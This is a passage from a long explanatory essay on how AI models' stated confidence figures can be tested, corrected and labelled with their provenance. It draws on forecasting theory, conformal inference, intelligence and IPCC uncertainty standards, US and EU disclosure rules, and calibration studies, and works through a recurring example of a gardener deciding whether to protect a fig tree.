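| Qwen3-8B, trained on that model's record | 0.017 | 0.86 | 0.037 | 0.81 |
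| Qwen3-8B, trained on eight models' records | 0.023 | 0.89 | 0.029 | 0.87 |

Looking up cases cut the larger predictor's calibration error by about a third but barely helped the smaller one. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a predictor needs some minimum ability to use them. The smaller one did improve slightly on trivia questions, where its error on Llama's answers fell from 0.136 to 0.119. The error always stayed above 0.10, which is unsurprising because five cases are too few to estimate the true rate well, and the predictor still has to turn them into a percentage by its own judgment.

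Training on records worked far better, but it is less clear how much of the improvement came from using a particular model's record. The trained predictor correctly judged whether the model would succeed 72% of the time when given only the question, 79% when also given the option the model chose, and 82% when given the full wording. When the researchers removed the model's name from the version given the chosen option but not the full wording, accuracy fell by less than three points.

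So the predictor uses knowledge of the subject as well as a record of many graded answers. It can often detect a wrong answer because it can produce the right one. For questions about figs in pots, it may have no more knowledge than the assistant, and would then have to rely on the record alone.

Calibration also depended on the subject. A predictor trained on the academic questions ranked answers to trivia questions as well as one trained on trivia, with an AUROC of 0.90 for both, but its ECE was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the predictor trained on trivia. Xiao and colleagues then used 5% of the trivia data, roughly 700 graded answers, to fit a curve that converts the predictor's figures into observed success rates. That reduced the ECE to 0.031. The garden center might therefore be able to correct a predictor trained elsewhere with several hundred phone calls, instead of collecting 10,000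 outcomes of its own.

A computed figure can contradict the answer beside it, for example if the app shows 60% and the answer contains the word "definitely." In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) rewrite the answer to match the figure. They estimate how confident its wording will sound to readers, correct that estimate with a formula fitted to graded answers, look up hedging phrases that suit the corrected figure, and have a model rewrite the answer using them. On questions like those used to fit the formula, this reduced calibration error by up to 58%.

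### What steady feedback guarantees

A fixed record of past cases is useful only if new cases resemble it. But if outcomes keep arriving, a forecaster can be sure of becoming calibrated without assuming anything about the future.

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved this by treating forecasting as a game against an opponent who chooses the weather. The opponent can defeat any fixed rule by working out each forecast in advance and making it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. But a forecaster can choose partly at random so that, over a long enough run, the share of wet days at each forecast figure is almost certainly as close to that figure as desired.

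Their later survey gives a short proof. Suppose the opponent had to reveal its plan, including the odds of any dice it will roll. The forecaster could then calculate the chance of rain each day, round it to the nearest tenth or hundredth, and be calibrated to within about the rounding error. So every plan has a good reply. The minimax theorem, a basic result about games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, then implies that a single randomized strategy works against every plan, even when the forecaster hasn't seen the plan.

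Adaptive conformal inference uses feedback in a simpler way. It produces a set of answers, such as a list of possible diagnoses, and aims for the set to include the right one 90% of the time. Ordinary conformal methods set the length of the list from past cases and assume that new cases are interchangeable with them. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop that assumption and adjust after every case:

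new α = old α + γ × (0.10 − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the list left out the right answer and 0 if it didn't. A lower α makes the list longer. With γ at 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès use, a miss lowers α by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss. Once α falls below zero, the list includes every possible answer and cannot miss, which stops α from falling further.

They derive from this a limit on how far the share of misses can be from 10% after T cases, whatever the data. If α starts at 0.10 and γ is 0.005, the limit is 0.905 / (0.005 × T), or 181/T. That is under two percentage points after 10,000 cases but 18 points after 1,000. A garden center with a few hundred cases a year would get no useful guarantee. It could raise γ to 0.05, which shrinks the limit to 19/T, but then the lists would swing between very short and very long.

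In practice the method can do much better than its worst case. Gibbs and Candès predicted the volatility of 12 stocks, using ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. With a fixed α, the ranges fell far short of that target for some stocks, including Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive rule, coverage stayed close to 90% for all 12.

Still, *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee than the usual one, because it holds only on average over the stream of cases. A list of possible diagnoses could almost always include the right one for common illnesses, often miss rare ones, and still reach 90% overall.

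### Calibration without knowledge

In Foster and Vohra's result, the forecaster needs only the list of past forecasts and outcomes, not a barometer or a theory of weather. As they write in the survey, a calibration test cannot distinguish such a forecaster from someone who knows the true probabilities.

Other tests don't solve the problem. The survey describes a theorem by Sandroni about any test that ends after a finite number of forecasts and will almost certainly pass someone who knows the true probabilities. For every such test, there is a way for someone who knows nothing about the subject to pass too, even if the test is kept secret.

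*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) offers the best reply to a critic who could conclude that a record only teaches a system to look reliable. It divides a forecaster's work into sorting days into groups and giving each group a probability. If it rains every other day, and a forecaster says 75% before each wet day and 25% before each dry one, the forecaster has sorted the days perfectly but given both groups the wrong probability.

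A record of past outcomes can correct a forecaster's percentages without changing how the forecaster sorts the days. Foster and Hart replace each forecast with the share of wet days among the *previous* days that had the same forecast. The forecaster's 75% soon becomes 100%, and the 25% becomes 0%. They prove that, in the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the amount that miscalibration had added to it, even if the weather follows no stable pattern. So the app can rely on the model, which has some knowledge of figs, for the sorting and take the percentages from the record.

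The rule cannot add distinctions that the model didn't make. GPT-5.6 Sol put all its answers to Sánchez's easier test in the top confidence band. A record that grouped answers by band would therefore show 83% for each, and the user still wouldn't know which to check.

Calibrated figures are useful no matter who produced them. Anyone who uses forecasts to make a decision can check afterwards how much better they would have done by choosing differently at each forecast figure. Foster and Hart (2026) show in *Proper Calibeating* that this regret is exactly the forecaster's calibration error, measured in the gains and losses of that decision. If the figures are calibrated, the regret is close to zero for every user, provided the stakes are bounded. A gardener with a $60 tree and one with a $600 tree could not have done better by treating "80%" as some other number, though they might have done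 better with a more knowledgeable forecaster.

### Forecasting questions

The outcomes of elections, price movements and court cases eventually become public, so forecasts about them can be checked. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which AI forecasting systems compete against experienced people. Unlike ordinary chat assistants, these systems usually combine a model such as ChatGPT or Claude with a program that takes it through a long research process (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*).

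Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to be statistically significant. The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in the spring of 2026. In the summer tournament, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points.

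Other results are similar. The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people.

These results don't show that computing confidence from a record works better than asking the model. Tournament scores depend on knowledge as well as calibration, and they don't show how each bot arrived at its probabilities. The tournaments do provide a record, with every forecast dated and every outcome public. If a bot that entered a tournament gives a bill an 80% chance of passing, its user can look up how often its earlier 80% forecasts came true. But organizers choose questions that will have clear answers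 by a set date, which excludes the gardener's question.

### Similar in what way?

To use a record, someone has to decide which past cases count as similar. Suppose 90% of the figs against north-facing walls survived and 40% of the figs in pots did. The gardener's tree is in a pot against a north-facing wall, and the record includes only two others like it. Should the app show 90%, 40%, or a number based on those two trees?

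Philosophers call this the reference class problem. They usually raise it against people who define probability as a frequency, but Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), argues that the rival accounts, including the subjectivist one, have versions of it. A model that states 80% without consulting any record therefore still has this problem, because it too has treated the tree as one of some kind, and nobody can see which. Roth and Tolbert, in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* (2025), make much the same point about trained models in general, which they see as finding groupings automatically.

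Roth and Tolbert concede that statistics cannot determine which reference class is right for a single case. They argue that the problem shrinks when a system makes many predictions, because a disagreement between two methods can serve as a test. Suppose one method bases its estimate on the wall and gives potted figs against north-facing walls a 90% chance of survival, while another bases its estimate on the pot and gives them 40%. The center collects outcomes for 100 such trees and finds that 60 lived. Both methods were wrong about this group, and the center can now correct both estimates to 60%.

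If such trees make up a tenth of all cases, the correction lowers the first method's overall Brier score by 0.1 × 0.30², or 0.009, and the second's by 0.1 × 0.20², or 0.004. A Brier score can't fall below zero, so only a limited number of such corrections are possible. Two methods that keep making them therefore cannot keep disagreeing widely about a large share of cases. A related standard, multicalibration, requires a method's predictions to match outcomes on average in each of many overlapping groups, such as potted trees, young trees and trees near the coast.

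That is a good answer for a hospital with thousands of patients or a company with millions of users, but it doesn't help with two trees. A narrower group has more similar cases but fewer of them, so the interval widens from the one for 50 cases towards the one for five.

Automatic lookup can also choose the wrong group. Xiao and colleagues' program picked cases by how similar their text was, so it could rate questions from Cornwall and Vermont as almost identical even though the winters differ. A predictor trained on outcomes could learn to give the place name more weight, if the record contains enough trees from both places.

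### When only the complaints come in

The few users who report back are a skewed sample, and this can badly distort a record. Suppose the model tells 100 gardeners that their fig will live, and 80 of the trees do. Half of the 20 gardeners whose trees died complain, and one in twenty of the others write to say thanks. The record then has ten wrong answers and four right ones, so the model looks 29% accurate when it was right 80% of the time. Ten times as many gardeners would produce the same 29% with a narrower confidence interval, so the wrong figure would look better supported.

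The solution is to choose which answers to grade before anyone knows the outcome. The garden center could pick 50 customers at random in October and call them in April. It would learn more from those calls than from thousands of complaints. Some customers won't pick up, but the center can calculate how much that could change the result. If it reaches 40 people and 34 of their trees survived, the survival rate for all 50 must be between 68%, if the ten missing trees all died, and 88%, if they all lived.

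Randomizing forecasts doesn't help when the forecast itself changes the outcome. A gardener who hears that her tree has a 30% chance of surviving may move it into the garage, and it survives. Based on that outcome, the app would raise its figure, and the next gardener would leave her tree outside. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) describes the extreme case, in which someone sees each forecast and makes the event happen only if the forecast was below 50%. The error is then always at least 50 points, and no method can guarantee calibration. In Foster and Vohra's setup, by contrast, the opponent had to choose the weather without seeing that day's forecast.

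The center can partly avoid this problem by having the model give the tree's chance of surviving outdoors without a wrap, then counting only the trees that stayed outdoors without one. That leaves fewer cases, and they may be unusual, since people who ignore a warning may have sheltered gardens.

### When the model changes

By April the company may have replaced the model whose answers the center recorded. The center can still use the record if it includes the questions and what happened to the trees. It can put last October's questions to the new model and grade the answers straight away, as long as the old model's advice didn't affect the outcome and the new model hasn't had access to the results.

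A trained predictor may need no new cases to judge a new model. Xiao and colleagues tested theirs on two models whose records were not in its training data. Its ECE was 0.017 for Phi-3-mini and 0.029 for Qwen3-32B, about as good as the 0.026 and 0.022 of predictors trained on those models' own records. Records therefore seem to carry over better between models than between subjects. But the training data included records from a smaller model in the same family as Qwen3-32B, and all the models date from about the same period. A later model that makes new kinds of mistakes could be harder to judge.

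The winters change too, and rerunning old questions cannot correct for that. The center could give recent cases more weight, but it would then have fewer cases to rely on and its figures would fluctuate more. Gibbs and Candès face the same tradeoff in setting γ, because the best value depends on how quickly conditions are changing. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) presents a follow-up method that adapts to the size of the change, but it still needs a continuing supply of outcomes.

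### Questions that never get an answer

Some claims have no outcome to record, such as claims about whether a fig tree that spent the winter in the garage would have survived outside, or why a dead author left a novel unfinished.

When a question never gets an answer, supporters of records can offer substitutes for the missing outcome. Experts could grade a sample of the app's answers, though the record would then measure agreement with experts. Or the app could use a record from similar questions that do get answers, such as those about the trees that stayed outdoors. But when Xiao and colleagues moved their predictor to a new subject, its percentages needed correcting with graded answers from that subject, and questions that never get an answer can't provide any. The app could still show the gardener which of its answers to doubt most, but it would have no record from which to calculate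 a percentage.

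## The case for saying where a confidence figure came from

An app with no record of outcomes can still display the model's own estimate of 80%. Supporters of provenance statements would allow this if the app labels the estimate as untested. They would also label figures computed from recorded outcomes, because two identical figures can be based on very different evidence, and a gardener who could see the difference would sometimes act differently.

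### Two garden centers

Suppose two garden centers have apps that compute confidence from past customers' trees, starting from a uniform prior. The first center has three cases like the gardener's, and all three trees lived. The second has 500, and 400 lived. If r of n trees lived, the formula is (r + 1) / (n + 2), which gives 4/5 for the first center and 401/502 for the second, so both apps show 80%.

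The gardener faces uncertainty about the claim, which is whether this particular tree will live, and uncertainty about the figure, which is how often trees like it live. The second kind is far greater at the first center. If she has to decide now and can learn nothing more, only the first kind matters. At 80% survival, going without the $15 wrap costs her $12 on average for a $60 tree, so she should skip it. The true survival rate may be higher or lower than 80%, but the calculation already averages over those possibilities.

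Suppose she then hears that a neighbor's fig, much like hers, died last winter. The first center's record becomes three out of four and its figure drops to 67%, so she should buy the wrap. The second center's figure stays at 80%.

A check should also be worth more to the first center than to the second. If the first center calls a fourth customer, it has an 80% chance of hearing that the tree lived. Its figure would then rise to 83%, and going without the wrap would cost $10 on average. If the tree died, the gardener would buy the wrap for $15. The average cost with the call is 0.8 × $10 + 0.2 × $15 = $11, which is $1 less than without it. That saving hardly justifies a call for one tree, but it does for a center that advises 200 owners of such trees. Learning the exact survival rate would save about $2.85 per tree. The second center gains nothing from one more call, because no single answer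 could bring its figure below 75%, where the wrap becomes worth buying.

| | 3 of 3 trees lived | 400 of 500 lived |
|---|---|---|
| Figure shown | 80% | 80% |
| Best choice now | No wrap | No wrap |
| After one more tree dies | 67%: buy the wrap | 80%: no wrap |
| Value of one more call, per tree | $1 | Nothing |
| Likely deaths among 100 such trees (90% range) | 1 to 53 | 13 to 27 |

The last row matters to someone who plants 100 trees and has to order replacements in advance. Uncertainty about the figure affects all 100 trees at once, so it doesn't average out the way luck with individual trees does.

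If the wrap cost $30, the gardener should buy it only when the confidence figure is below 50%. Neither the neighbor's dead tree nor one more call could change her decision, so she could ignore the note.

A model's own untested figure is a harder case, because nobody has done the averaging and the figure may be well above the model's accuracy, as GPT-5.6 Sol's was on Sánchez's financial documents. Suppose the gardener thinks the survival rate of trees that an untested model rates at 80% is equally likely to be 85% or 55%. Her own probability that a tree survives should then be 70%. Going without the wrap would cost her $18 on average, so she should buy it even if she can learn nothing more. If untested figures tend to be too high, a note that the figure is untested matters even for a single forced bet.

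A note can also mislead. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described people who would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever color they had to pick. For a single draw, they have no reason to expect a worse result from the unknown urn. A gardener with the same aversion might reject the first center's 80% when she should use it.

### Likelihood and confidence in intelligence reports

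Intelligence analysts have long had to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. In October 2002, American agencies produced an estimate of Iraq's weapons programs that was badly wrong. The National Intelligence University lists it among estimates that used confidence language without explaining that language. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring reviews of how analysts express uncertainty. A 2007 directive, ICD 203, required analysts to give their level of confidence and explain its basis.

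The later version, *Analytic Standards* (2015), comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. It calls for two separate judgments. The first is how likely an event is, in fixed terms such as "likely" for 55–80% and "very likely" for 80–95%. The second is the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgment, which depends on factors such as the quantity and quality of the sources. Analysts who state a confidence level must not put it in the same sentence as a likelihood.

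The ban prevents sentences such as "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely," which a hurried reader could take as one very strong claim or as two separate ones. An analyst should instead write that an attack is unlikely and say in a separate sentence that confidence is low because the judgment relies on one informant. Under the directive, analysts should also explain what causes the uncertainty and, where appropriate, what new information would change it. A companion directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires them to cite a source whenever a confidence level depends on it.

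Copying this scheme into a chat assistant would achieve little. Analysts rate the basis of their own judgments, and a model could do the same by writing "high confidence" next to its 80%. That would only add a second claim that nobody has checked, and the reader could ask how confident the model was in that one, and so on. A useful note has to report something that happened outside the model, such as a garden center calling 500 customers. Someone can verify those calls, and the app can attach the note without asking the model.

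### How climate scientists and doctors rate evidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had trouble keeping its two scales, likelihood and confidence, separate. The IPCC's *Annex A* (2010) describes how working groups expressed uncertainty in the 2007 report. One group mostly used likelihood, another combined likelihood with confidence, and a third rated the evidence only in words. The confidence scale was itself numerical, with "high confidence" meaning about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. A reader could therefore see two probabilities for one finding.

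In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) took the numbers out of the confidence scale. Authors choose one of five levels, from very low to very high, based on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and how much experts agree. The likelihood scale keeps its percentages, with "likely" meaning at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. Authors can give a full probability distribution for a quantity that scientists understand well, but may give only the direction of change, or just describe the evidence, when understanding is poor.

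Doctors face a similar problem when they read in a review that a drug prevents, say, 20 strokes per 1,000 patients. Many panels that write medical guidelines use a system called GRADE to rate their certainty in such an estimate as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. The panel lowers the rating if the studies have serious flaws, conflicting results or too little data, if they only partly match the question, or if unfavorable results seem to have gone unpublished. It can raise the rating of observational studies for reasons such as a very large effect.

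Two of these reasons also apply to a model's confidence. In GRADE, imprecision means there is too little data, which is the problem at the center with three trees. Indirectness means the data don't closely match the question, which would be the problem for a model tested on puzzles about marbles and mugs and then asked about figs. Testing that model on more puzzles would reduce the imprecision but not the indirectness.

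GRADE still relies on judgment, and two panels can rate the same studies differently. But panels have to give their reasons, so a doctor who disagrees with a rating can see which judgment they disagree with. Someone who disagrees with a bare "80%" can't do this, because it comes without reasons.

### A chain of weighings

Measurement scientists rely less on judgment. They call a reading traceable if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations connects it to a reference, with a stated uncertainty at each step. Suppose a pharmacist weighs a powder on a balance. A technician has checked the balance against a set of weights, with an uncertainty of 4 milligrams. A laboratory had checked those weights against a national standard, with an uncertainty of 3 milligrams. If the two errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is √(3² + 4²) = 5 milligrams. An uncalibrated balance may show the same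 weight to the same number of digits, but the pharmacist has no such figure for its error.

The reference for the gardener's 80% is what happened to trees like hers. A garden center can check the model's figures against that reference directly by comparing them with what happened to its customers' trees. An untested 80% hasn't been compared with any outcomes. A developer's calibration test on trivia compares the model's figures with the wrong outcomes, because a model's accuracy varies from subject to subject, whereas a gram is the same in the laboratory and the pharmacy.

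### The American rule that is about to lapse

The United States has already tried mandatory disclosure for predictive software in hospitals. A federal rule called HTI-1 required developers of certified health-record software to provide "source attributes" for predictive tools such as sepsis alerts. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) counts 31 of them, including who paid for the tool, what data it was trained on, how the developer validated it and how well it performs. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), users had to be able to read them in plain language, on the screen or by clicking through.

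HTI-1 let developers skip testing a tool on data from outside their own organization, but the software had to make clear when there was no information about such a test. Of the rules described here, HTI-1 comes closest to requiring a statement of where an untested figure came from, although the attributes describe a tool as a whole rather than each prediction.

In December 2025, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which had written the rule, proposed to withdraw the requirement. Its Federal Register notice (2025) reports developers' complaints that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the attributes. ONC also said it had no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had looked at one. It had estimated that the requirement could save up to $3 billion over ten years by leading hospitals to choose better sepsis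 tools, but it now found no evidence of such benefits. Developers also objected that many technology companies selling similar tools did not have to comply.

The lack of any record of use is weak evidence that nobody used the attributes. The software had been in use for less than a year, and a hospital committee that rejected a poorly tested tool would have had no particular reason to publish its decision. Still, ONC had predicted large benefits, and neither it nor the developers could cite any.

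In a letter about the proposal, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the withdrawal. Some argued that the label's real readers are the hospital staff who choose and oversee software. Despite this opposition, ONC dropped the source attributes, though it removed only 14 of the program's 60 certification criteria after proposing to remove 34. Pennic (2026) notes that developers will also no longer face federal certification audits of how they monitor their models for declining performance.

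The requirement stays in force until its withdrawal takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress on the new rule. After that, a hospital that wants the information will have to ask for it in its contract.

The distinction between clinicians and committees helps defend the hospital rule, but the gardener has no committee to read the details for her. If doctors don't click through to 31 attributes, she won't either. A note for her would have to be a line or two next to the figure, and HTI-1 provides little evidence about whether people would read that.

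Nonalgorithmic also describes a case in which one extra number would have been useful. Medicare, the American health insurance program for older people, is testing AI systems that review requests for treatment. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the total rose to 84% after review by human clinicians. The clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. A reversal doesn't prove that the AI was wrong, but a patient who knew that rate would have good reason to insist on a human review. The public learned the rate only because someone had kept a record and a campaign group sued to obtain it.

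### What European law asks for

Two articles of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, set accuracy requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people for credit. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout a system's life, and the instructions for use must state that level and how the provider measured it. Article 13 requires the instructions to also include the accuracy that the provider has tested and that users can expect, and any foreseeable circumstances that could change it.

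Article 13 covers part of what a gardener or a doctor would want to know, since a revised treatment guideline is a foreseeable circumstance that could make a medical assistant less accurate. But the instructions go to the deployer, the bank or employer that uses the system, and neither article requires a note beside each output. The Act also requires accuracy without mentioning calibration, so a provider could truthfully declare that its system is right 83% of the time and omit that its average stated confidence is 98%.

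These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Under that timetable, neither article applies to anyone in December 2026. A chat assistant that gives advice on fig trees would not count as high-risk even after those dates.

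### What the laboratories publish

No law requires disclosure, so it depends on the developers. With each major release, they publish a system card or model card describing how they tested the model. The two surveys described earlier found no calibration metrics in the reports on major releases after GPT-4, though neither covers the models of late 2026.

The GPT-4 report compared the probabilities that the model gave to the options in multiple-choice questions with how often those options were right. It did not test the model's stated confidence. The expected calibration error rose from 0.007 before the final stages of training, which turn a raw model into an assistant, to 0.074 afterwards. People using ChatGPT saw neither figure next to their answers, and the increase shows that a calibration result may no longer hold after further training.

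More recent cards often include a related measure of how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined. OpenAI's April 2025 card for o3 reports that the model answered 59% of a set of questions about public figures correctly and made something up on 33%. If it declined the rest, about 64% of the answers it gave were right. That is a useful starting point for judging o3's answers about public figures, but the card doesn't show whether the model sounded less sure when it was wrong.

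Users do see a standing reminder that the assistant can make mistakes. The reminder is true, but it is the same for every answer, so people soon stop noticing it, and it can't help them tell a tested 80% from an untested one.

### Why not leave the figure out?

Perhaps the app shouldn't show a figure that nobody has tested. A number looks like a measurement, and a gardener may remember "80%" long after forgetting the note beneath it. The IPCC's guidance is a precedent, since it requires authors to describe the evidence in other ways when they know too little to give a probability.

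A note on where a confidence figure came from doesn't help when no person reads it, as in software that automatically accepts every answer above a certain confidence. Such a note would not have stopped any of the extra errors that Alves and Vermeersch's probe let through on new material. When software like this is used on new material, it should ignore the scores and send every answer to a person until someone has graded some answers of that kind.

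Leaving out a confidence figure can deprive a human reader of useful information. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's ratings of open conjectures were far too high, but a mathematician who never saw them would not have known which ones to start with. For three of the models that guessed authors' ages, hiding the confidence would have lost no useful information. Nobody can tell whether a model's confidence is informative without grading some of its answers.

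If the app removes the 80%, the wording of the answer will still convey confidence. "Your fig will come through the winter" sounds surer than "Your fig should come through the winter." The gardener will judge from that wording, which is just as untested as the number and harder to check because readers attach different probabilities to "should." To withhold the model's confidence completely, the developer would have to make every answer sound equally sure, which would also be misleading.

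ODNI's rules for analysts weigh against withholding a figure, because they discourage them from avoiding difficult judgments merely to reduce the risk of being wrong, and call for clear statements that others can later check for accuracy. If an app never shows a figure, nobody can grade it unless the app records it. The app could record figures without displaying them, and start showing them once someone has graded enough cases.

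### Would a better figure make the note unnecessary?

Supporters of calibration training and of outcome records could reply that correcting a figure is better than adding a note about where it came from. If 90% should be 80%, the developer should change it instead of expecting the gardener to adjust it using the note. Few people would try, and those who did would often get it wrong.

They are right about known errors. But the two garden centers had already made every correction their records allowed, and their figures still warranted different decisions once the neighbor's tree died.

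An app could deal with that by showing a range. The 90% interval is 47% to 99% for the center with three trees and 77% to 83% for the one with 500. A range is shorter than a sentence and conveys most of what the gardener needs to know about the size of the record.

The range doesn't show a doctor whether the record fits her case. In the earlier example, two clinics received the same answers, and 80% of them were right in the first country and 50% in the second. If the developer had graded 500 answers in the first country and found 400 right, the app would show 80% in both clinics, with a range of 77% to 83%. A doctor in the second clinic would see a narrow range centered 30 points too high. If the app also stated where the developer had graded the answers, she would at least have a reason to wonder whether the figure applied to her patients.

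Most people buy cheese by weight without asking to see the scale's calibration certificate. They can do this because an inspector has checked the scale and put a sticker on it, and because a kilogram is the same for every customer. If someone regularly graded an assistant's answers on the kinds of questions its users ask, the gardener could rely on a stated confidence of 80% in much the same way, and her note could be as short as the inspector's sticker.

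## What has to be true before a figure counts as tested

There is no fixed procedure for testing a model's stated confidence, as there is for checking a shop's scale against known weights. A developer could grade 20 trivia answers by a lenient rule, using a prompt that no customer will send, and truthfully call the model's confidence tested. To judge whether that test is relevant to the gardener's 80%, someone needs to know how the developer asked for the figure, what counted as a right answer and how many answers were graded.

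### The same answers after different prompts

Kim and Kang measured how much the prompt matters. Five small open models answered questions from four datasets and stated a probability for each answer, which made 20 combinations of model and dataset. The researchers then kept the answers, stated probabilities and grades fixed, and changed only the text that came before each answer when measuring its token confidence.

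The answers had an average token confidence of 0.15 when they followed the bare question. The same answers averaged 0.73 when they followed the prompt that had produced them, which asked for a short guess and a probability. Token confidence was too low in 18 of the 20 combinations with the bare question and too high in all 20 with the full prompt.

Researchers often compare stated confidence with token confidence to decide which to rely on. With the bare question, their expected calibration errors (ECE) differed by 0.304 on average. Changing the prompt changed that difference by 0.287, and in 8 of the 20 combinations it reversed which measure looked better. It also changed how well token confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, with its AUROC going from 0.57 to 0.76. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70, so either measure could look like the better guide to which answers are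 wrong.

Most of the change came from telling the model to give only a short guess, and asking for a probability had little further effect on the ranking. A correction fitted under one prompt also worked less well under the other. When Kim and Kang fitted a curve that converts token confidence into observed accuracy and then switched prompts, the Brier score was on average 0.05 to 0.15 worse than with a curve fitted under the new prompt, depending on the type of curve and the direction of the switch.

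They turned these results into a checklist for anyone who compares the two kinds of confidence.

| What to report | What happened when it varied |
|---|---|
| The prompt and settings that produced the answer | Under the full prompt, answers produced there had token confidence 0.19 higher than answers from another prompt |
| That token confidence and the grade both refer to the model's own answer | Using the answer key's wording instead cut token confidence from 0.73 to 0.27 |
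| The full text before the answer when reading token confidence | The ECE difference moved by 0.287 |
| How token probabilities combine into one figure | It moved by 0.05 to 0.06 |
| The grading rule and answer format | A stricter rule moved it by up to 0.18 |
| AUROC as well as ECE | ECE depends on the model's accuracy, and AUROC does not |
| How the tester calculated ECE, including its bands | The ECE difference moved by less than 0.03 |
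| An interval for the difference | Five of 13 apparent reversals in AUROC could have been chance |
| The source and exact wording of any answer supplied to the model | Stated confidence moved by 0.11 between two accepted wordings |

Published work sometimes omits some of this. Kim and Kang looked at 15 methods from 12 earlier comparisons. Only 11 of the descriptions fully specified the text before the answer, and code was available for seven. They picked the studies by hand, so these counts don't show how common the omissions are.

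The stated figure, which the gardener sees and which Kim and Kang held fixed in their main experiment, also depends on the prompt. In *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2026), a model made predictions about patients from tables of clinical data. Its stated confidence averaged 86% without worked examples in the prompt and 94% with them. Adding evidence about which measurements mattered raised its accuracy from 49% to 52% without examples, and from 68% to 75% with them, but left its confidence unchanged. A hospital that tested one prompt and then installed the other would show doctors figures averaging eight points higher or lower than those it had tested.

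The grading rule can change measured accuracy even when the prompt stays the same. Under Kim and Kang's usual rule, which accepts an answer that contains the right one, accuracy averaged 49% over 15 combinations. When they required an exact match, the same answers scored 39%. Gardeners have a similar problem, because a fig can freeze to the ground and sprout again from its roots. If 80 of 100 trees are alive in spring but 15 of those lost everything above the soil, one gardener might record 80% survival and another 65%.

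### Passing one test and failing another

Before calculating ECE or AUROC, it makes sense to ask whether a model's confidence is related at all to whether it is right. Cacioli (2026), in *Screen Before You Interpret*, borrows this check from personality questionnaires, where psychologists, before interpreting the results, look for people who answered "true" to everything.

Cacioli gave 20 models 452 two-option questions and, after each answer, asked the model to keep or withdraw it. A model fails Cacioli's screen if it keeps at least 95% of its wrong answers or withdraws at least half of its right ones, provided there are enough cases to rule out chance. It passes only if it withdraws wrong answers measurably more often than right ones. Fifteen models passed, four had inconclusive results, and DeepSeek-R1 failed because it withdrew 95% of its right answers.

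The same 20 models had also answered academic questions with a stated confidence from 0 to 100. DeepSeek-R1's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.77. So did the confidence of two models whose results on the first test were inconclusive because they kept nearly all their errors. Three Gemma 3 models that had passed the first test were at or near chance, between 0.50 and 0.57. Across all 20 models, results on the two tests were almost uncorrelated (−0.07). The response format and the subject changed together, so it is unclear which was responsible. The distinction hardly matters in practice, since someone moving a model from a test to an app usually changes both.

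The verdict also depended on what counted as high confidence. On the academic questions, 24 of 33 models failed when the cutoff was 50, because they almost never stated a confidence below that. Raising the cutoff to between 90 and 95 let 28 or 29 pass. Cacioli recommends choosing one cutoff in advance, ideally the one the finished system will use.

This paper is a good argument for publishing the details of a test. Its first version reported that DeepSeek-R1's confidence was badly inverted, with more confidence in wrong answers than in right ones. But the model had declined to answer 71 questions, and the testing program had recorded each refusal as a confident wrong answer. For another model, 980 of 1,500 confidence figures were 50s that the program had filled in when it couldn't find a number. On a set of free-text questions, the automatic grader had marked 83 right answers wrong, about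 half of the errors it recorded. One was "(1+√5)/2," which the answer key listed as "golden ratio."

### Eighteen out of twenty

Suppose a tester grades 20 answers that a model gave at 90% confidence, and 18 are right. The match is perfect, but many other true accuracies could easily have produced it. The standard way to find them is to keep every possible accuracy p that lies close enough to the observed share r, given n graded answers:

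|r − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For 18 out of 20, an accuracy of 70% just qualifies, because it is 20 points below the observed 90% and the limit is slightly more than 20 points. The range extends up to about 97%. This range is called the Wilson interval. Unlike the garden center's intervals, it needs no prior, and it covers the true value about 95% of the time instead of 90%.

| Right answers at a stated 90% | Compatible with a true accuracy of |
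|---|---|
| 18 out of 20 | 70% to 97% |
| 180 out of 200 | 85% to 93% |

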